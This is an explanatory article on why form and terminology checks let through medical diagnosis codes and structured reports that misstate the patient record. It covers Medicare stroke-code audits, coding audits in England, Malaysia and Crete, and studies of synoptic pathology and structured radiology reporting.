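# When checks for form and terminology pass outputs that are substantively wrong

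## What do form and terminology checks test, and what do they leave untested?

Hospitals, insurers and researchers exchange much of their medical information as codes, filled-in fields and data files, which software usually tests before anyone uses them. A *form check* tests whether the output has the required syntax, fields and data types. A *terminology check* tests whether its codes or terms are in an approved list and allowed where they appear. Both can run without the *source*, meaning the record, image, transcript or document that the output is supposed to represent. An output can therefore be *valid but wrong*, meaning that it passes both checks but contains a *content error*. A content error is a statement, value or code that is false or unsupported by the source, or a missing fact that should be there.

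A diagnosis code is a short string that stands for a disease, an injury or another reason for seeing a doctor. The most widely adopted set is ICD-10, the tenth revision of the World Health Organization's International Classification of Diseases. The United States uses an expanded version, ICD-10-CM. Its current rules are in the *ICD-10-CM Official Guidelines for Coding and Reporting* (2026), from the National Center for Health Statistics (NCHS) and the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, the public insurance for older and disabled Americans. Yuan, Shing and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Reliable Clinical Coding with Language Models*, put the number of billable codes at about 72,000. *Code Like Humans*, by Motzfeldt, Edin and colleagues (2025), describes how coders look up a term in an alphabetical index, follow it to a candidate code, and then confirm in a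 tree-shaped list that no more specific code fits.

A structured report is a medical report with fixed headings and fields instead of free prose. A radiologist describing a tumour enters its size, location and perhaps stage, often from menus, and the software can block filing until all required fields are filled.

Language models, the programs behind chatbots, now produce both kinds of output. A developer gives the model a clinical note or a transcript and asks for the contents in a set format. A *schema* defines that format in machine-readable form, listing the fields, their types and the values they may hold. Some systems also use constrained decoding, which lets the model choose only pieces of text that keep the output valid.

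### Six things a check can test

Suppose a patient who had a stroke two years ago and recovered fully visits a clinic about blood pressure. The doctor's note mentions the stroke under past history. The correct code is Z86.73, "Personal history of transient ischemic attack (TIA), and cerebral infarction without residual ...". (A cerebral infarction is a stroke from a blocked blood vessel, and a transient ischemic attack is a brief episode that resembles one.) The coder instead enters I63.9, which is for a stroke in its acute phase.

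Both codes are real. Unbound Medicine's *I63.9* lists that code as billable under the label "Cerebral infarction, unspecified", and RapidClaims' *Z86.73 Personal history of transient ischemic attack (TIA), and cerebral infarction* lists the other as billable too. CMS and NCHS also name Z86.73 in their guidelines. The mistake is easy to make because the label of I63.9 doesn't include the word "acute" and the entry includes "Stroke NOS" (not otherwise specified), so a coder who searches for just "stroke" may well choose that code.

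**Syntax.** The most basic test is whether a program can read the output. A data file, for example, must have closed brackets and correctly placed commas. An ICD-10-CM code must have three to seven characters, so I63.9, which has four, passes.

**Required fields and types.** The next check is whether every required field has a value of the right type, such as a date where a date belongs or a number for an age. CMS's *Detailed OPPS Program Edits*, an older list of tests for hospital outpatient claims, lists a blank principal diagnosis under its first entry. The stroke claim has a diagnosis in the diagnosis field, so it passes this check too. It would also pass if the coder had left out the old stroke and entered only high blood pressure, because no rule sets how many further diagnoses a patient should have.

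**Membership in an approved list.** The Medicare Code Editor, which screens claims for inpatient hospital stays, includes a terminology check. According to CMS's *Update to the Internet Only Manual (IOM) Publication (Pub.) 100-04 Chapter 3* (2025), the program compares every diagnosis code with a table of valid codes, and if a code is not in the table, the contractor processing the claim returns it to the hospital. A clinic visit does not go through this program, but the same kind of test would apply. The code I63.9 is in the table, so it passes.

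Passing a list check is weak evidence that a code is correct. In the task that Yuan and colleagues set, a patient's visit calls for up to 12 codes out of some 72,000, and a list check accepts any of the 72,000. They give the example of a language model that produces I11.0 (hypertensive heart disease with heart failure) when the correct code is I11.9 (the same disease without heart failure). The error adds a serious illness to the patient's record, but a list check would miss it because both codes are on the list.

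A check can also test whether fields in the output are consistent with one another. According to CMS, the Code Editor looks for conflicts between diagnosis and age, such as an enlarged prostate in a 5-year-old or a 78-year-old who gives birth. Either the diagnosis or the age must be wrong in these cases, and the program can detect this without any other information about the patient. It also rejects a code for the effects of an underlying disease when it is entered as the main diagnosis.

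ICD-10-CM has rules about which codes may appear together. An "Excludes1" note marks two codes that a coder should not normally report together, such as those for the congenital and acquired forms of one condition. An "Excludes2" note permits the pair, since a patient may have both conditions. AAPC's *ICD-10-CM Code for Cerebral infarction, unspecified I63.9* shows Z86.73 in an Excludes2 note under I63. This is medically sensible because people who have had one stroke do have others, but it means that even a claim with both codes would pass.

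Software can apply only some of the checks at this level from fixed tables. For example, CMS and NCHS allow an exception to Excludes1 when the two conditions are unrelated. In unclear cases, which a table cannot settle, they tell coders to ask the doctor.

The first test that could stop the stroke code is a consistency test that compares the claim with the patient's other records. An acute stroke is an emergency that needs hospital treatment, so a stroke code from a doctor's office is suspicious if no hospital reported a stroke for that patient in the same year. *CMS Potentially Overpaid Medicare Advantage Organizations $462 Million* (2026), an audit by the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), selected its cases this way. Such a mismatch is grounds for suspicion but doesn't prove the code wrong. If only the claim is available, I63.9 passes the first four levels.

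A code is **supported** if the source backs it, and checking this requires a person or program to read the clinic note. The note here describes a stroke two years ago and no new one. CMS and NCHS instruct outpatient coders not to code conditions that doctors have already treated and that no longer exist, so I63.9 fails the check. They allow a history code as a secondary code if the old condition affects current care. Yuan and colleagues formalize this kind of check as clinical code verification, a task that takes a note and a set of candidate codes and requires a yes-or-no decision on each code. A decision is correct if it matches the codes that expert annotators chose.

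Checking at this level requires knowing the coding rules as well as the patient's note. If the patient has lasting weakness from the old stroke, Z86.73 is wrong too, and the coder needs a code from category I69, which covers the after-effects of strokes.

A code can be supported by the note and still be false about the patient, and the coding rules accept this. Under the CMS and NCHS guidelines, a provider's statement that the patient has a condition is enough to assign the code, whatever clinical criteria the provider used. So if the doctor had carelessly written "acute stroke" in the clinic note, the note would have supported I63.9. And if the event two years ago was a seizure that the hospital mistook for a stroke, Z86.73 is the correct code for the note even though the patient never had a stroke then.

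When a hospital discharges an inpatient with a "probable" or "suspected" diagnosis, the guidelines require the coder to code the condition as if it existed, though they forbid this for outpatients. A coder who follows the rules can therefore record a disease that the doctor only suspected. If the patient doesn't have the disease, comparing the code with the note won't reveal the error. Finding it would take other evidence about the patient, such as brain scans or a fresh examination.

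Form and terminology checks test an output's syntax, its fields and whether its terms appear on an approved list. They also test consistency rules that can be written as a table. They do not test whether the output's claims are supported or true.

### How many errors a check leaves behind

Two rates measure how well a check finds content errors. The *detection rate* is the share of outputs with content errors that the check flags. The *false alarm rate* is the share of outputs without content errors that it flags. If a check flags a file because of a missing bracket, but the diagnosis in the file is correct, that counts as a false alarm even though someone has to fix the bracket.

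In an invented example, 200 of 1,000 outputs are wrong. A form check flags 5% of the wrong outputs and 1% of the right ones. A content check, which compares each output with its source, flags 80% of the wrong outputs and 5% of the right ones.

| Check | Right outputs passed | Wrong outputs passed | Share of passed outputs that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 800 | 200 | 20% |
| Form check | 792 | 190 | 19.3% |
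| Content check | 760 | 40 | 5% |

An output that passes the form check is about as likely to be wrong as an unchecked one. If the content check were then run on the outputs that passed, and its two rates stayed the same, the share of wrong outputs among those passing both checks would fall to about 4.8%.

The general formula is short. If p is the share of outputs that are wrong to begin with, d the detection rate and f the false alarm rate, then the share of passed outputs that are wrong is

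p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)].

A check multiplies the odds of error (wrong outputs per right output) by (1 − d)/(1 − f). This factor is 0.95/0.99, or 0.96, for the form check and 0.20/0.95, or 0.21, for the content check. These factors do not depend on how many outputs were wrong at the start.

The number of outputs a check rejects is a poor guide to its value. A check that rejects 30% of the wrong outputs and 30% of the right ones may look rigorous because it rejects 300 of every 1,000, but the share of errors among the outputs that pass is the same as it was before the check.

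The content check also flags correct outputs. In the example, it flags 200 outputs, of which 160 are wrong and 40 are correct. If only 2% of outputs were wrong, it would flag 65 in every 1,000, and only 16 of those, about one in four, would be wrong. The share of errors among the passed outputs would still fall from 2% to about 0.4%, but whoever pays the reviewers may not think this reduction justifies the expense.

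### Why form checks became the default

Form checks are still useful because they stop outputs that nobody can read, outputs with essential parts missing, and outputs whose codes have no meaning. A lookup catches nonbillable headings, codes that lack a required seventh character, and codes that have been deleted. HCC Buddy's *I63*, for instance, marks I63 as a nonbillable heading in the edition that took effect in October 2026, so a claim that gives only I63 does not identify a billable diagnosis. Norwood's *New 2027 ICD-10 codes are out (effective Oct. 1)* reports 190 new diagnosis codes and 30 deletions for that edition, so software that nobody has updated will produce codes that no longer exist.

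Such faults also cause errors later in processing. Medicare pays for inpatient stays according to groups of similar cases, and a program called the Grouper assigns each stay to its group. CMS states that the Grouper treats its input as accurate without checking it. The Code Editor is meant to clean up that input first.

The main attraction of a form check, though, is probably that it needs no source and no expert. The Code Editor works from the patient's age, sex and discharge status, the discharge date, and up to 25 diagnoses and 25 procedures, all of which are on the claim. An insurer can run the test on every claim without asking a hospital for notes, and the same claim gets the same result every time.

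Checking codes against the patient record takes more work than checking their form. Motzfeldt and colleagues cite an average of about 30 minutes for a professional to code one inpatient case, and certification as a coder takes several months of training. At that rate, 1,000 cases take about 500 hours. Checking existing codes may well be faster than assigning them from scratch, but a person or a program still has to obtain the record and read it.

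When a Medicare contractor returns a claim because of an invalid code, CMS requires the hospital to review the medical record or its face sheet (the summary page) and enter the correct code. Checking the resubmitted claim against the list of valid codes cannot confirm that anyone did so, because any other code on the list would also pass.

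## How often do valid diagnosis codes misstate the medical record?

To find out how often valid codes are wrong, someone has to check them against the patients' records. In a coding audit, the auditors draw a sample of cases and obtain the records. A second coder then recodes each record or decides whether it supports the submitted code. The auditors compare the results and calculate what the payer would have paid with the corrected codes.

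An auditor usually has to code the whole record afresh, rather than only check the submitted codes, to notice a diagnosis that the first coder left out. Overpayments and underpayments can also cancel out. If a hospital received £500 too much for one patient and £500 too little for another, the gross error is £1,000 but the net error is zero.

The choice of sample matters even more. The error rate among cases that already looked suspicious may be many times higher than the rate among all cases, which a random sample of all cases would estimate.

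### A stroke code without a hospital record

In Medicare Advantage, private insurers provide Medicare benefits. CMS pays them monthly for each enrollee, and the amount depends partly on the diagnoses that doctors and hospitals recorded the previous year. A code for an acute stroke raises the payment, but a code for a past stroke does not.

In its May 2026 audit, HHS OIG counted 773,999 enrollees with an acute stroke code on a physician or hospital record in 2020. After some exclusions, such as people in hospice care, it found 240,401 enrollees who had such a code from a physician on one to five dates but none from a hospital that year. CMS had paid their insurers $477 million because of those codes.

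The auditors randomly sampled 100 people from three bands of payment size, then dropped three who were in another type of plan. The insurers produced the medical record behind the claim for 93 of the remaining 97. A senior coder read each record and accepted the diagnosis code if they found support for it. Otherwise, a second coder read the record, and if the two disagreed, a supervisor made the decision.

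None of the 97 codes passed review. In 68 cases the record showed an earlier stroke but no current one, the same mistake as with the invented clinic patient above. One of these records listed an April 2019 stroke under past history, and CMS's own data included that year's hospital record. In another 22 cases the coders found no support for an acute stroke. One patient had weakness on one side from an old stroke, and the wrong code cost the insurer money because the correct one pays more.

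The remaining six failures were paperwork problems, which do not show that the diagnosis was false. Insurers could not find four of the records, a fifth was illegible, and the sixth was signed by a pharmacist, whose diagnoses CMS does not accept for this purpose. For the other 91 of the 97 people (94%), coders read an acceptable record and found that it did not support the code.

From this sample, the auditors estimated that CMS overpaid insurers by $462 million in 2021, with a 90% confidence interval of $442 million to $477 million. They call the overpayments "potential" because they read only the records behind the flagged physician claims, and some other record might have supported the diagnosis. Such records are probably rare, because no hospital reported a stroke for any of these people that year. In 34 earlier reports on individual insurers, the inspector general's reviewers similarly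 found no support for 1,146 of 1,185 acute stroke diagnoses.

Almost every code the flag picks out is therefore unsupported. The audit does not give the overall error rate of acute stroke codes, because the auditors sampled nobody from the other 533,598 enrollees. But if nearly all the flagged codes are unsupported, then at least roughly 31% of the enrollees with an acute stroke code had an unsupported one, even if every code outside the flagged group was right.

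Some of those other codes are surely wrong, since hospitals make coding errors too. And if a patient is hospitalized with a stroke in January and a doctor enters the acute code again at an October check-up, the October code is wrong, but the January hospital record keeps the case out of the flagged group.

How many errors the flag misses depends on the unknown share of unflagged enrollees who also had an unsupported code. Assuming all 240,401 flagged enrollees had one, the flag would catch about 96% of enrollees with unsupported codes if that share were 2%, and about 69% if it were 20%. The audit is compatible with either rate.

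The flag comes from a *corroboration rule*, which checks a diagnosis against other events that should appear in the claims if the diagnosis is true. The rule needs only claims data, so running it takes little more effort than a terminology check. CMS did not use it. CMS's filters tested, among other things, whether a code came from an acceptable type of provider, and the stroke codes passed. Of the 63 insurers in the sample, 59 told the auditors that they had measures to prevent wrong stroke codes, but only 25 reported procedures to detect and correct them. One insurer said it had begun to remove acute stroke codes that did not appear on an inpatient record.

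HHS OIG recommended that CMS adopt a procedure to stop payments in such cases. CMS neither agreed nor disagreed, and OIG's website lists the recommendation as open and unimplemented.

### Rules for other diagnoses

The inspector general had already published its method so that insurers could search their own data. GuideWell's *Office of Inspector General Toolkit* (2024), a newsletter from a health insurance group, quotes the rules.

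| Diagnosis | What makes the code suspicious |
|---|---|
| Acute stroke | One physician claim in the year and no hospital claim for an acute stroke |
| Heart attack | One physician or outpatient claim and no inpatient claim within 60 days before or after |
| Embolism (a clot that blocks a blood vessel) | One diagnosis in the year and no anticoagulant drug dispensed |
| Lung, breast or colon cancer | One diagnosis in the year and no surgery, radiation or chemotherapy within six months before or after |
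| Prostate cancer | The same, for patients aged 74 or younger |
| Possible typing error | Several diagnoses of one condition and a single diagnosis of an unrelated one with a similar code |

The stroke rule here is narrower than the one in the 2026 audit, which allowed up to five dates. The typing-error rule covers slips that a terminology check can't catch because the mistyped code is also valid. For example, a coder who swaps two digits can turn I720, a code for a blood vessel disease, into I270, which CMS groups with heart failure. The inspector general's staff identified 3,780 scenarios in which such a slip could raise a payment.

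HHS OIG's *Toolkit*, published in December 2023, reports that medical records did not support about 70% of the high-risk diagnosis codes that OIG auditors had reviewed, and more than 90% for some diagnoses. RAAPID, a vendor in this field, cites figures from the *Toolkit* for the eight groups it describes in detail, where 4,081 of 4,543 codes, or 90%, were unsupported. The shares ranged from 79% for embolism to 96% for stroke and breast cancer. The 70% figure covers OIG's wider audit record.

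Results also vary between insurers. In an audit of Aetna, HHS OIG found that the records did not support the diagnosis codes in 155 of 210 sampled cases (74%). In an audit of one Humana contract, published in December 2025, the figure was 218 of 240 (91%).

### What the insurers object to

Insurers have usually disputed HHS OIG's methods and recommendations, but the office reports that they generally did not dispute its findings on the codes themselves. *OIG Audit of Humana Medicare Advantage Contract Underscores Continued Scrutiny*, by WilmerHale, a law firm that represents insurers, sets out Humana's arguments.

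Humana's main objection is to how CMS prices a diagnosis. CMS estimates how much extra patients with a given code cost by using claims from traditional Medicare, where the government pays doctors and hospitals directly. Those claims are largely unaudited. Suppose an acute stroke adds $10,000 to a patient's yearly costs and an old one adds nothing. If half the acute stroke codes in traditional Medicare are really old strokes, the average extra cost per code is $5,000, and CMS pays insurers that amount. An insurer with 100 such codes, half of them false, receives $500,000, which covers the extra cost of its 50 acute strokes. If auditors strike out the 50 false codes, the insurer receives only $250,000 for the same patients.

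The argument needs traditional Medicare data to contain similar errors, and there is good evidence that it does for strokes. HHS OIG's *Incorrect Acute Stroke Diagnosis Codes Submitted by Traditional Medicare Providers* (2020) covers people who moved from traditional Medicare to Medicare Advantage. The auditors reviewed 582 of 8,437 such people, each with one suspicious stroke code from a physician, and found that almost all the codes broke federal requirements. This sample also came from flagged cases, so it doesn't show how much errors lower the price of a stroke code. The inspector general replied to Humana that CMS can make an adjustment before it collects any money.

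Humana also argued that the audits lean towards finding overpayments, because auditors ask for records to support the codes an insurer submitted and do not look for diagnoses it failed to submit. The inspector general answered that searching for missing codes was outside the audit's scope, though its auditors give credit when they find that another code should have replaced the one under review.

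In September 2025 a federal court struck down the CMS rule on extending sample results to an insurer's whole contract, but the legal question is still open. Milliman, an actuarial firm, notes that the judge ruled on procedure rather than substance, and Georgetown Law's litigation tracker shows that the government has appealed. Both of Humana's arguments concern how much money is due, so even if Humana is right about the price of a stroke code, the code still misstates the patient's record.

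### Audits of ordinary hospital care

Error rates are much lower when auditors don't select suspicious codes. CMS measures overpayments across all of Medicare Advantage, and for fiscal year 2025 it attributed 5.51% of the programme's spending to unsupported diagnoses. The share of codes that were unsupported may differ. Revenue Cycle Advisor's *CMS publishes FY 2025 improper payment figures* (2026) reports a total improper payment rate of 6.09%, or $23.67 billion.

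England has published audit results on the codes themselves. Its Payment by Results system grouped hospital stays and set a price for each group, much as Medicare does. From 2007/08 the Audit Commission, then the country's public spending watchdog, ran an audit at every acute trust (an organisation that runs one or more National Health Service hospitals). *Findings of the national PbR data Assurance Framework* (Peskett, Davis and Saunders, 2008) describes how auditors recoded 300 episodes of care per trust from the clinical records.

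In the first year, 15.1% of primary diagnoses and 13.4% of primary procedures were wrong, but only 9.4% of payment groups were. *Audit finds no proof of coding gaming*, from HFMA, the association of health service finance staff, gives the range between trusts as 0.3% to 52%. The gross error was about £3.5 million, or 5% of the money in the sample, but the net effect was close to zero. The commission found no real evidence that hospitals were choosing codes to raise their income. In Public Finance's *Payment by results undermined by coding errors* (2008), a health service official said hospitals coded too inaccurately to be able to do this.

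The commission used 23 indicators of data quality to recommend which areas to audit at each trust, so the samples were not purely random and the error rates may be somewhat higher than for all hospital care. HFMA's *Boost for accuracy but coding errors remain* describes the audits as random samples in four specialties, which would fit with this targeting if the auditors chose an area first and then drew episodes from it at random. According to WiredGov's *Report shows year-on-year improvement but still too many medical coding errors*, a release on the second year, the samples are too small to describe a whole trust.

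In the second year, 8% of payments were wrong. By 2009/10 the error rate for codes had fallen from 16% to 11%, according to HFMA, but the error rate for payment groups had risen slightly. The commission attributed the increase to a new, more detailed set of groups, in which a wrong code is more likely to move a patient from one price to another.

Later audit rounds concentrated on suspected problems. For 2012/13, the Audit Commission's *Payment by Results Data Assurance Framework* reports that 8.0% of audited hospital stays changed price, ranging from 0% to 49% across trusts. Many errors were omissions. One coder left out a patient's Parkinson's disease, which affected the patient's mobility and could complicate treatment of a leg problem. Adding it raised the price of the stay from £2,050 to £3,336.

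CHKS's *The quality of clinical coding in the NHS* (2014) covers 50 trusts in 2013/14, where 7.0% of sampled stays changed price. The direction of the net error depended on who picked the cases. In the half of each trust's sample that focused on patients' additional illnesses, hospitals had charged £55,676 too little overall. The local bodies that pay for care chose the other half, often from areas that worried them, and there hospitals had charged £35,042 too much overall.

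CHKS also found that some rules about the form of an entry caused errors in its content. Limits in the coding software led to mistakes at 24% of trusts. Some systems rejected the fifth character of a diagnosis code or restricted how many diagnoses a coder could enter.

The cleanest random sample comes from a teaching hospital in Malaysia. Azzeri, Wan Musaludin and colleagues drew 445 discharges from four groups of departments for *Factors Affecting the Accuracy of Clinical Coding in the Casemix System* (2026). A medical officer and coding experts reassigned the principal diagnosis without seeing the original code, and a senior expert settled disagreements. The original code was right in 340 cases (76.4%). It was right 81% of the time when the discharge summary stated a clear primary diagnosis, but in only 21 of 53 cases (about 40%) when it did not.

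The largest review, *Achieving Robust Medical Coding in DRGs Systems* (Platis, Papaioannou and colleagues, 2024), covered a random sample of 133,922 cases from the hospitals of Crete in the first year of a new payment system there. Auditors changed the primary diagnosis in 6.61% of cases, a secondary diagnosis in 27.63% and the payment group in 6.7%. About 58% of the sample were one-day stays, which are simpler to code. Among longer stays, auditors changed 11.40% of primary diagnoses and 12.35% of payment groups. Some of the figures are hard to reconcile, since the paper reports that only 21.76% of all cases needed a coding change, yet 27.63% had a different secondary diagnosis.

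### Why the rates differ so much

| Audit | Cases | What the auditors counted | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| HHS OIG, stroke codes from 2020 | Suspicious codes only | Acute stroke codes | 100% |
| HHS OIG, audits up to 2023 | Suspicious codes only | High-risk diagnosis codes | About 70% |
| Peskett and colleagues, England 2007/08 | All acute trusts, in areas chosen partly by benchmarking | Primary diagnoses | 15.1% |
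| The same audit | The same | Payment groups | 9.4% |
| Azzeri and colleagues, Malaysia 2023 | Random | Principal diagnoses | 23.6% |
| Platis and colleagues, Crete | Random | Primary diagnoses | 6.6% |
| The same audit | The same | Payment groups | 6.7% |

Targeting explains the gap between the top two rows and the rest. Targeting suspect hospitals raises the rate less than targeting stroke codes with no hospital record, because suspect hospitals still code most patients correctly, while nearly all of those stroke codes are unsupported. CHKS compared 40 English trusts that had a record of poor coding or other warning signs with 10 trusts chosen at random, and found that 9.5% of stays changed price in the first group and 7.1% in the second. Both figures are above the overall average of 7.0%, perhaps because CHKS averaged them in different ways.

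The error rate also depends on what auditors count. If one of a record's ten diagnosis codes is wrong, the error rate is 10% by code and 100% by record. It may be zero by payment group, because many wrong codes lead to the same price as the right ones. In Crete, only 26% of cases passed the audit without remarks, but 93% kept their payment group. The error rate by payment group may be enough for an insurer, but a researcher who uses the codes to count diseases needs the rate by code.

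Auditors generally find more errors when they include secondary diagnoses, because coders must decide which of a patient's other illnesses to list and can easily miss one. In the English audits of 2012/13, the average error rate was 11.2% for primary diagnoses and 15.3% for secondary ones. Azzeri and colleagues suggest that including secondary diagnoses is one reason an earlier Malaysian study had an error rate of 49.8%, about twice theirs. Secondary diagnoses can't explain why their own rate is higher than the English and Greek ones, because they checked only the principal diagnosis. But they counted any code that differed from the experts' code as wrong, even a near miss, which may have raised their rate. Four coders produced all the codes, so the result may not apply to other hospitals. A systematic review that they cite found accuracy between 50.5% and 97.8%, with a median of 83.2%.

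Incentives probably affect which errors go uncorrected, since an insurer has little reason to look for a wrong code that raises its income. The English hospitals also earned more for sicker patients, but their errors roughly cancelled out. In Crete, most of the corrected payment groups were worth more to the hospital than the original ones. Coders who are new to a system or short of time leave things out. The stroke error can also occur without a financial motive, since physicians in traditional Medicare made it too, although their earnings did not depend on an insurer's risk payments.

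### What an auditor's verdict establishes

An auditor's verdict is one person's reading of a record, and another auditor might read it differently. The American, Malaysian and Greek audits all had some procedure for addressing this. In Crete, a second team rechecked 46,762 cases and changed the primary diagnosis in 6.8%, close to the 6.61% in the main audit. These similar rates do not establish that the auditors agreed on individual cases, because they could have changed different ones, and the paper does not report how often they agreed case by case. Scoring a language model against human codes has the same problem, since another person might have coded the record differently.

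Some disagreements come from the coding rules. English coders were supposed to record certain additional illnesses only when they were clinically relevant, but doctors rarely noted which ones were, so the auditors treated every illness in the notes as relevant. These optional illnesses made up 46% of the additional illnesses that coders had left out, so a different convention would have produced fewer errors. CHKS also counted irrelevant codes as errors, although the standard English audit method excludes them from its final figures.

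One case in the stroke audit is harder to judge. The patient's record did contain a diagnosis of stroke, but the doctor had sent the patient home with a follow-up in 12 months. The reviewer rejected the code, reasoning that a patient with an acute stroke would have been sent to the emergency room. The reviewer was very likely right about the patient. But under the coding guidelines, a provider's diagnosis is sufficient, and Humana has complained that the inspector general's reviews require more than the guidelines do. Whether this code was an error depends on whether "stroke" in the note meant a current stroke, and on whether a coder may use the treatment plan to decide.

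Auditors can also agree with a coder because both relied on the same poor source. The Malaysian experts worked from the discharge summary, as the original coders may have done. In England, the Audit Commission found summaries that differed from the full patient record. At one trust, 113 of 147 wrong secondary diagnoses came from poor information in the summaries. An auditor who read only those summaries would have passed many of these codes.

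Even a careful audit against the full medical record will confirm a wrong diagnosis if the record itself is wrong. Insurers in Medicare Advantage can arrange health risk assessments, often in the patient's home, and the diagnoses from these visits count towards payment. According to the American Hospital Association's summary of an inspector general's report, diagnoses that appeared only in these assessments or in linked record reviews brought insurers an estimated $7.5 billion for 2023. The data showed no other visits, tests, procedures or supplies for those conditions. A coder who checked the diagnoses against the visit notes might well find them supported. The inspector general suggests that either the diagnoses are inaccurate or patients with serious conditions did not get the care they needed.

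## Do structured reports contain fewer wrong statements, or only fewer gaps?

Many of the wrong codes in the English audits came from poor discharge summaries, so one way to prevent errors is to improve the documents doctors write. Radiologists and pathologists have tried this by replacing prose with forms. A form makes it harder to leave something out, but it may or may not make the entries more accurate, and many studies have measured only completeness.

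### From prose to pick lists

Nobel, van Geel and Robben (2021), in *Structured reporting in radiology*, distinguish two levels of structure. At the first, a template supplies headings or a checklist, and the radiologist writes or dictates under each one. At the second, the radiologist picks the content from drop-down menus or clickable decision trees, and some systems build sentences from the choices.

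Some templates also contain default text, usually a normal finding for each organ, which the radiologist changes only if the scan shows something else. The template in *Structured reports of pelvic magnetic resonance imaging in primary endometrial cancer*, for example, came with normal or common findings already ticked. The software then used the ticked findings to write the diagnostic impression, the conclusion that a busy doctor may read first. With this design, a wrong default can reach the conclusion without anyone typing it.

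Pathologists call structured reporting *synoptic reporting*. The College of American Pathologists publishes checklists for each type of cancer, and its definition of a synoptic report requires each item to be on its own line with the answer beside it. *Impact of template-based synoptic reporting on completeness of surgical pathology reports* (Schaad, Berezowska and colleagues, 2023) describes templates of this kind at the University of Bern. Hash signs in the template marked notes to the pathologist, and the software blocked the electronic signature until the pathologist had removed them all. With this form check in place, no leftover notes appeared in the signed reports.

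A report is *complete* if every required item has an entry, and *accurate* if the entries are right. The line "Vascular invasion: not identified" fills a required entry whether or not the cancer has grown into a blood vessel. Someone has to look at the tissue again to check whether the line is accurate.

### Forms fill gaps

Baranov, Nagtegaal and colleagues (2019), in *Synoptic reporting increases quality of upper gastrointestinal cancer pathology reports*, studied reports from across the Netherlands on surgically removed cancers of the oesophagus and stomach. They counted a report as complete if it contained every item that Dutch guidelines recommend, including tumour type, depth of invasion, lymph nodes and whether the cancer reached the cut edges. Of 1,148 narrative reports, 56.4% were complete, compared with 97.0% of 1,311 synoptic ones.

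The form helped most with items that pathologists tended to forget, such as the tumour's size, grade and location. It could hardly improve how often depth of invasion was reported, because 99% of narrative reports already included it.

The share of narrative reports that were complete also rose, from about 43% in 2012 and 2013, before the form came into general use, to 56.4% later. Baranov and colleagues mention feedback from a national audit and the concentration of this surgery in fewer hospitals as possible reasons. They did not adjust for differences between individual pathologists, and those who adopted the form early may already have been more thorough. Still, neither the overall rise nor the differences between pathologists seems likely to account for a gap of 40 percentage points.

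The Dutch researchers did not check the entries against the tissue. They did find about the same mix of tumour types among the oesophageal cancers in both formats, which weakly suggests that the menus did not push pathologists towards one answer. Individual mistakes that cancelled out would not show up in that comparison.

Other studies also found that structured reports are more complete. *The effects of implementing synoptic pathology reporting in cancer diagnosis* (Sluijter, van Lonkhuijzen and colleagues, 2016) reviewed 33 studies, 14 of which measured the completeness of whole reports. Thirteen of the 14 found an improvement. All 33 were observational, and the reviewers warn that journals may have published favourable results more readily.

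The review also contains weak evidence that forms can change the examination itself. A pathologist who finds only a few lymph nodes in removed bowel may miss cancer that has spread to others, and international guidance sets a minimum of 12. In all five studies that counted the nodes, the average number rose after pathologists began using a checklist or form. A field for the number of nodes may prompt a pathologist to look for more, which would make the cancer's stage more accurate as well as the report more complete. But the number may also have risen because surgeons began removing more tissue over the same years.

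In Bern, synoptic reports contained 98% of the mandatory items, and narrative reports contained 77%. The gain was much larger for lung cancer than for colon cancer, where pathologists had already been dictating from a template and narrative reports contained 93% of all items. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from reminding pathologists what to include, which even a simple checklist can do. One item, "Additional pathologic findings", appeared less often in the synoptic reports, perhaps because a note in the synoptic template asked only for relevant findings. A count limited to mandatory items would not have shown that decrease.

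Doctors who receive structured reports usually like them, but their approval doesn't measure accuracy either. In *Structured template for standardised reporting of non-contrast computed tomography*, Glienke, von Bargen and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned scans of patients with urinary stones to a template or to free text. Five urologists rated 40 reports each and gave the structured ones an average of 5.83 out of 6 for overall satisfaction, compared with 4.18 for the free-text ones. They judged how clear and useful the reports were, so a clear report that placed a stone in the wrong kidney could have scored well.

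### An accuracy score of 12.5%

In *The influence of structured reporting on the accuracy of head and neck*, Weimer, Künzel and colleagues (2026) describe a randomised study of ultrasound reporting by 128 doctors on a training course, most of them still training in a specialty. Each doctor received the histories and ultrasound images of two patients and reported on them either in free text or with a template. The structured reports averaged 77.3% for accuracy, and the free-text reports 12.5%.

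Taken literally, a score of 12.5% would mean that seven out of eight statements were wrong. That is hard to believe of doctors who had performed about 100 ultrasound examinations on average, and how the researchers built the score suggests another explanation.

For each case, experts wrote a master report covering the disease and the normal state of every other region. The researchers divided it into items worth 30 to 37 points in all, with more points for items that mattered more to the diagnosis. Two specialists awarded points for the items that a participant had described correctly, and the score was the share of the maximum. Weimer and colleagues do not say outright that a missing item earned no points, but scoring out of a fixed maximum implies it. If so, leaving out a fact lowered the score as much as getting it wrong.

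Normal findings also earned points. Doctors were instructed to report as unremarkable any structure that the images did not show. A template makes this easy, but a doctor writing prose may not bother. Suppose a case is worth 35 points, 28 for normal regions and seven for a tumour. A doctor who describes only the tumour, without error, scores 20%, while one who ticks every normal region but gets everything about the tumour wrong scores 80%.

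Weimer and colleagues acknowledge that counting normal structures may favour the template, and that their score differs from diagnostic accuracy.

The separate completeness score was 72.4% for structured reports and 20.5% for free text. The free-text reports therefore left out most of the expected items, which probably explains most of their low accuracy score. Dividing accuracy by completeness would not give the share of written statements that were right, because the two scores use different points. For the structured reports, the result would be 107%.

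Completeness and accuracy were strongly correlated across all the reports in the study (r = 0.85), mainly because the template raised both. Among the structured reports alone, the correlation was only 0.30, so differences in completeness accounted for about 9% of the variation in accuracy. Among the free-text reports, there was no significant correlation.

The template clearly led doctors to record many more correct facts. It may also have reduced false statements, but the published scores don't separate them from omissions.

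### Counting wrong statements

Hawkins and colleagues, at Cincinnati Children's Hospital, counted errors in the text of reports. In their first study, from 2012, pre-filled templates alone did not change the error rate, according to a summary by Nobel and colleagues. The department then spent 18 months building a library of structured reports. AuntMinnie's *Structured radiology reports reduce error rate* reports that the staff kept only the statements that a diagnosis required.

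In the second study, *Creation and Implementation of Department-Wide Structured Reports* (Hawkins, Hall and colleagues, 2014), two radiologists compared 644 of the new reports with recordings of the dictation. They found at least one non-grammatical error in 26% of the reports, down from 33% in the earlier sample. Omissions that changed the meaning of a phrase or sentence fell from 3.5% of reports to 1.2%, and default statements that contradicted the dictation fell from 3.9% to 0.8%.

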